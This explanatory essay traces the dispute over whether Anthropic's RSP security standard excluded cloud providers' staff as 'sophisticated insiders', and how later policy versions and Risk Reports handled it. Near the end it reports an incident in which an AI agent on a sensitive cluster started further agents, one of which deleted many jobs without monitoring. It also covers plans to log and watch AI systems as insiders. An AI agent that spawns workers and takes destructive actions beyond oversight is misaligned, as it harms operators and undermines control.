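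Employees are better placed than the public to judge whether Anthropic was meeting its standard. Under version 2.2, ordinary staff receive summaries of the reports on capabilities and safeguards, and a smaller group sees nearly complete versions. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must promptly tell the board about any breach that poses a material risk. In early 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and let employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. People outside the company may still never learn of a problem reported this way.

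The policy also provides for an outside review of compliance about once a year, which covers procedure and expressly excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the board had approved version 2.2, or that Anthropic had written the required report on its safeguards, without checking whether an engineer could have stolen the weights on 13 May.

Anthropic's later remarks concern the amended standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a separate accusation about cloud companies. In November 2025 Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company had made no exceptions to its ASL-3 requirements for the deployments Habryka named. Those requirements had stopped covering sophisticated insiders six months earlier. When Anthropic introduced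 version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026, it wrote that ASL-3 had proved feasible, but the security standard it had implemented was again the narrower one.

California's SB 53, passed later in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic did both for version 2.2, so the same amendment would probably satisfy the law today. A developer might also argue that a revision it calls minor is not material. And it can explain why its new standard is adequate, as Anthropic did, without revealing whether it was meeting the old one.

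## Whom does the exclusion cover, and does it still apply?

Version 2.2 excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights", so the size of the group depends on what counts as such a system. Taken literally, the phrase includes every server that runs Claude, because the server uses the weights to produce each reply. Paying customers would then have access too, which Anthropic cannot have meant. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only the machines on which someone can open or copy the weight files. The tools that researchers use to train, test and modify models without handling the files fall between these two readings.

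Greenblatt worried in May 2025 that the exclusion might cover a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. It would if research tools count. The words "can request" widen the group further by including people whose requests a colleague would turn down. Six months later, a dispute about cloud companies raised the possibility that the exclusion also covered people who do not work for Anthropic.

### The charge about cloud companies

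Anthropic offers Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit in data centres that those companies control. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, raised the problem in a short post by about September 2025. He linked to a paper in which Anthropic describes how to protect a model from whoever runs the hardware. Habryka sent Anthropic a longer version of the argument, and a month or two later, in November, he published it as *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. It has five steps:

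1. The ASL-3 Security Standard covers "corporate espionage teams" and makes no exception for those of Anthropic's own suppliers.
2. Claude is available in many regions of each cloud, which suggests that the weights are in many ordinary data centres and not only in specially secured ones.
3. If a senior executive at a cloud company ordered a theft, the company's own team could reach the machines and conceal what it was doing.
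4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights.
5. Anthropic is therefore not "highly protected" against these teams, and is probably in breach of its policy.

The fourth step relies partly on Anthropic's paper. Most of the protections the paper recommends were not yet standard in data centres, which Habryka took as a sign that Anthropic's providers lacked some of them.

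Habryka also considered whether cloud companies might fall under a different exclusion, which covers about ten non-state groups able to exploit previously unknown flaws. He answered that a cloud company would not need such flaws to steal from its own data centre. But the exclusion depends on a group's abilities, not the method it chooses, and Google or Microsoft could plausibly find and exploit such flaws. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion also applies to Google, which has comparable models of its own and so would gain little dangerous capability from a copy of Claude. Habryka's better argument was that a list long enough to include Amazon and Google would probably run well past ten organisations. Neither of the Anthropic employees who replied to him relied on this exclusion.

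On the day Habryka published, Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and Nvidia. He suspected that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's or Google's and would let in a wider range of attackers, though he said he was "really not confident" of this. He wrote that his concern was "the RSP meaning anything at all", and he did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless.

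### Two replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, the security officer, replied that Anthropic extends its ASL-3 protections to every cloud deployment, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka took this to mean that no provider could extract the weights even if its executives wanted to, and asked Clinton to confirm this. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May amendment dealt with the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders.

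Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, made the same point in public. He wrote that the threat Habryka described was out of scope for the RSP, and he pointed to the changelog entry for 14 May.

The later answers make Clinton's public assurance much weaker than it first seemed. If ASL-3 does not cover cloud providers' executives, Anthropic could apply it in every data centre and still leave the weights exposed to them. Habryka concluded that Anthropic regarded its providers' employees as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders. He called this an extreme stretch of the word "insider", though "not wholly inconsistent".

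### Who is an insider?

Karnofsky looked up "insider risk" and found a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which he thought supported a broad meaning: an insider is anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them. He considered this a natural category because such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and because a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. The second reason is weaker for a supplier's staff, since the supplier hires them.

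Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He had asked between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found Karnofsky's reading natural. This was an informal poll by one side of the argument. He also cited answers from Claude and Gemini, but these add little to the text he gave them. Another commenter searched RAND's report on securing model weights and found one passage that gives employees as an example of insiders, which implies that there are others, though the report discusses only employees almost everywhere else.

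The text of version 2.2 supports Habryka. The footnote is attached to the words "internal employees", and the changelog justifies the exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who could steal a model. An Amazon executive is not an internal employee of Anthropic, and that justification does not apply to one. Elsewhere, the policy addresses partners by requiring Anthropic to document how a model meets the standard on their systems.

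Habryka gave an extreme example of what the broad reading would allow. Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the head of a rival company and still comply, because the recipient would have become an insider. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could treat a theft as a security incident even if the thief was out of scope. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic would have broken its policy.

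### Access or authorisation?

Habryka estimated that about 2,000 to 3,000 people would be sophisticated insiders under Karnofsky's definition, at least twenty times the 50 to 100 assumed by the readers he had consulted. Karnofsky replied that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Neither published a count. If Karnofsky was right, adding the partners less than doubles the group, and its size depends mostly on how many of Anthropic's own staff qualify, which was Greenblatt's original question.

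Habryka objected that authorisation was irrelevant, because a thief is by definition willing to act without permission and the footnote refers to access to systems, not to authorised access to weights. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee defending the amendment in public, then acknowledged that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Six months after the amendment took effect, he was not sure, "even after asking around", why the footnote's central phrase was worded as it was.

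The two men therefore disagreed about both halves of the definition. The table shows which people who might help a corporate espionage team would count as insiders under each of three readings. The last column uses a literal reading of the footnote's words about access, so anyone with such access counts as an insider, whoever employs them.

| Person | Habryka: Anthropic's own people with access to the systems | Karnofsky: anyone authorised to access the weights | Anyone with access to the systems |
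|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer authorised to access the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anthropic engineer who maintains the machines but is not authorised to access the weights | Excluded | Covered | Excluded |
| Cloud employee authorised to access the weights | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |
| Cloud technician who can reach the machines but is not authorised to access the weights | Covered | Covered | Excluded |

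Karnofsky accepted that his clarification put the cloud technician back in scope. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against partners' employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He added that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. He had first argued that Habryka's threat was out of scope, but by the end he thought that much of it was in scope and that Anthropic could handle it.

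Habryka thought this revived the original charge, because most data-centre managers and cloud executives presumably have no authorised access to the weights. He was 75% confident that a neutral third party would prefer his interpretation. Karnofsky was unconvinced, though not confident either, and they did not reach agreement. Karnofsky's comments did not settle how Anthropic would apply the footnote, since the policy leaves that to the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive.

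### Could a cloud company take the weights?

Another commenter defended the providers on technical grounds, citing Amazon's Nitro System as an example of what any competent cloud company does. Amazon designed Nitro so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and it enforces this in the hardware. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. The commenter concluded that physical access to a server doesn't necessarily let someone read the data on it.

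Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections, and that a mildly sophisticated team could probably do it again. The two were partly discussing different situations. Nitro is good evidence that a rogue technician would struggle, but weaker evidence that a company whose leaders had decided to steal would, because that company designs and runs the protections. Another critic complained that Habryka had not examined the other technical and contractual safeguards that customers use when they cannot fully trust a provider. Outsiders could not examine those safeguards either, because Clinton, understandably, did not discuss partnerships.

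Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at the current level of AI. Habryka thought it about 50% likely that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a team capable of it. He put the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year at about 6%. He compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which happened even though it was ruinous to the company's reputation.

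When a critic on Twitter objected that Microsoft had far too much to lose, Habryka responded with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's market value depends on having the best model, and stolen weights would make this ten percentage points more likely. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable in expectation if getting caught cost less than 30% of that value. The critic answered that executives would face prison, which this calculation leaves out, and put the chance of such a theft at about zero.

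The standard lists corporate espionage teams regardless of how likely they are to attack. Even if the critic is right that an attack is unlikely, that is a reason to rewrite the standard, but it doesn't mean Anthropic meets it. Habryka said that openly declining to protect against major American competitors would have been "a fine call to make".

Karnofsky's own view of the danger implied a much lower standard. At this level of capability, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought it was enough to stop "most opportunistic attackers", which is close to Anthropic's description of ASL-2 security.

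### Insiders in version 3

Karnofsky said he would argue for a clarification or revision in the next version of the policy. Habryka suggested explicitly exempting major compute providers, using a different word for the excluded group, or at least defining "insider". Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, adopted none of these suggestions and instead removed the detailed security standard, including the footnote. Karnofsky had written in November that so much specific detail was probably a mistake, and Anthropic said in February that it had found its old lists of required controls "overly rigid".

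The exclusion now appears in a different document, the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months under version 3. The first report, from February 2026, excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. It defines them, as before, by access to "systems that process model weights", again without explaining the phrase. An appendix is worded more loosely, excluding "sophisticated insiders, or insiders who have persistent access" as if these were separate groups, although the report's definition counts any insider with persistent access as sophisticated. The appendix also applies the exclusion to safeguards against misuse, whereas version 2.2 applied it only to security.

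Anthropic's reason had also changed. In May 2025 it argued that the threats did not warrant protection against these insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them, along with the most capable state attackers, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both statements can be true, and the newer one may apply more to states than to staff. But Anthropic had no reason to build a protection it considered unnecessary, and by saying that it has not yet achieved this protection, it admits that a risk remains. The later explanation also makes it more plausible that difficulty played some part in the original decision.

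The second Risk Report, in August 2026, kept the exclusion. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic added that no leading AI developer could yet stop such attackers. Corporate espionage stayed in scope, and the summary mentions no exception for cloud companies. Anthropic acknowledged that weights were becoming harder to protect as it added computing capacity from providers whose security was not equally mature, which gives some support to Habryka's general concern.

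The controls Anthropic describes only partly address his scenario. In February it reported that only approved devices managed by Anthropic could log in to systems containing the weights, and that it blocked sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These measures obstruct a cloud employee who tries to log in with stolen credentials, but do less against someone who controls the underlying machine. Anthropic's threat analysis does include physical attacks and the compromise of cloud infrastructure, but in August it redacted its caveats on six of its ten main controls.

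Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, still does not define "insider" or mention compute providers' staff. It commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections and links to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement to explain what they are. That announcement came after the exclusion, so Anthropic can keep this commitment without protecting the weights from sophisticated insiders.

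Whom the exclusion covers matters less now. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to delete the weights if its security fell short and it could not make up the shortfall by other means. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report, or track and report noteworthy departures. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

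Version 3.4 also narrowed employees' access to the Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to share the full text with all staff who hold regular clearance. It now promises to share it with at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. This limits what an insider could leak, but fewer employees can check the passages hidden from the public.

### Plans to watch insiders

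Anthropic now deals with insiders mostly through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that it does not treat as firm commitments. One goal is to have "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical work and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by insiders. It counts its own AI systems as insiders. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists weight security among the measures that restrain its models inside the company.

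Logging would help catch an engineer who misuses approved access, and the risk of being caught might deter one. But it would not necessarily stop the copying, and a plan for internal development does not obviously cover a cloud company's technicians. Logging was also incomplete in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log set an AI agent to work on a highly sensitive computing cluster. The agent started others, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the agents from the damage, and its monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

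Anthropic has moved faster on jailbreaks, which it ranked above theft in 2025. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building an internal system to find jailbreaks, almost three months early.

For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry go much further than ASL-3, with controls on employees and contractors "up to and including the company's CEO". In April 2026, some contractors at outside data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including one that was not generally available, but they did not reach the weights.

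The same recommendations contain a limited version of the exemption Habryka had suggested. Developers under a credible, industry-wide safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. If Google and Microsoft joined such a regime, Anthropic would no longer need to guard against theft by either company. The exemption would come from the rules they had accepted, not from a broad definition of "insider".
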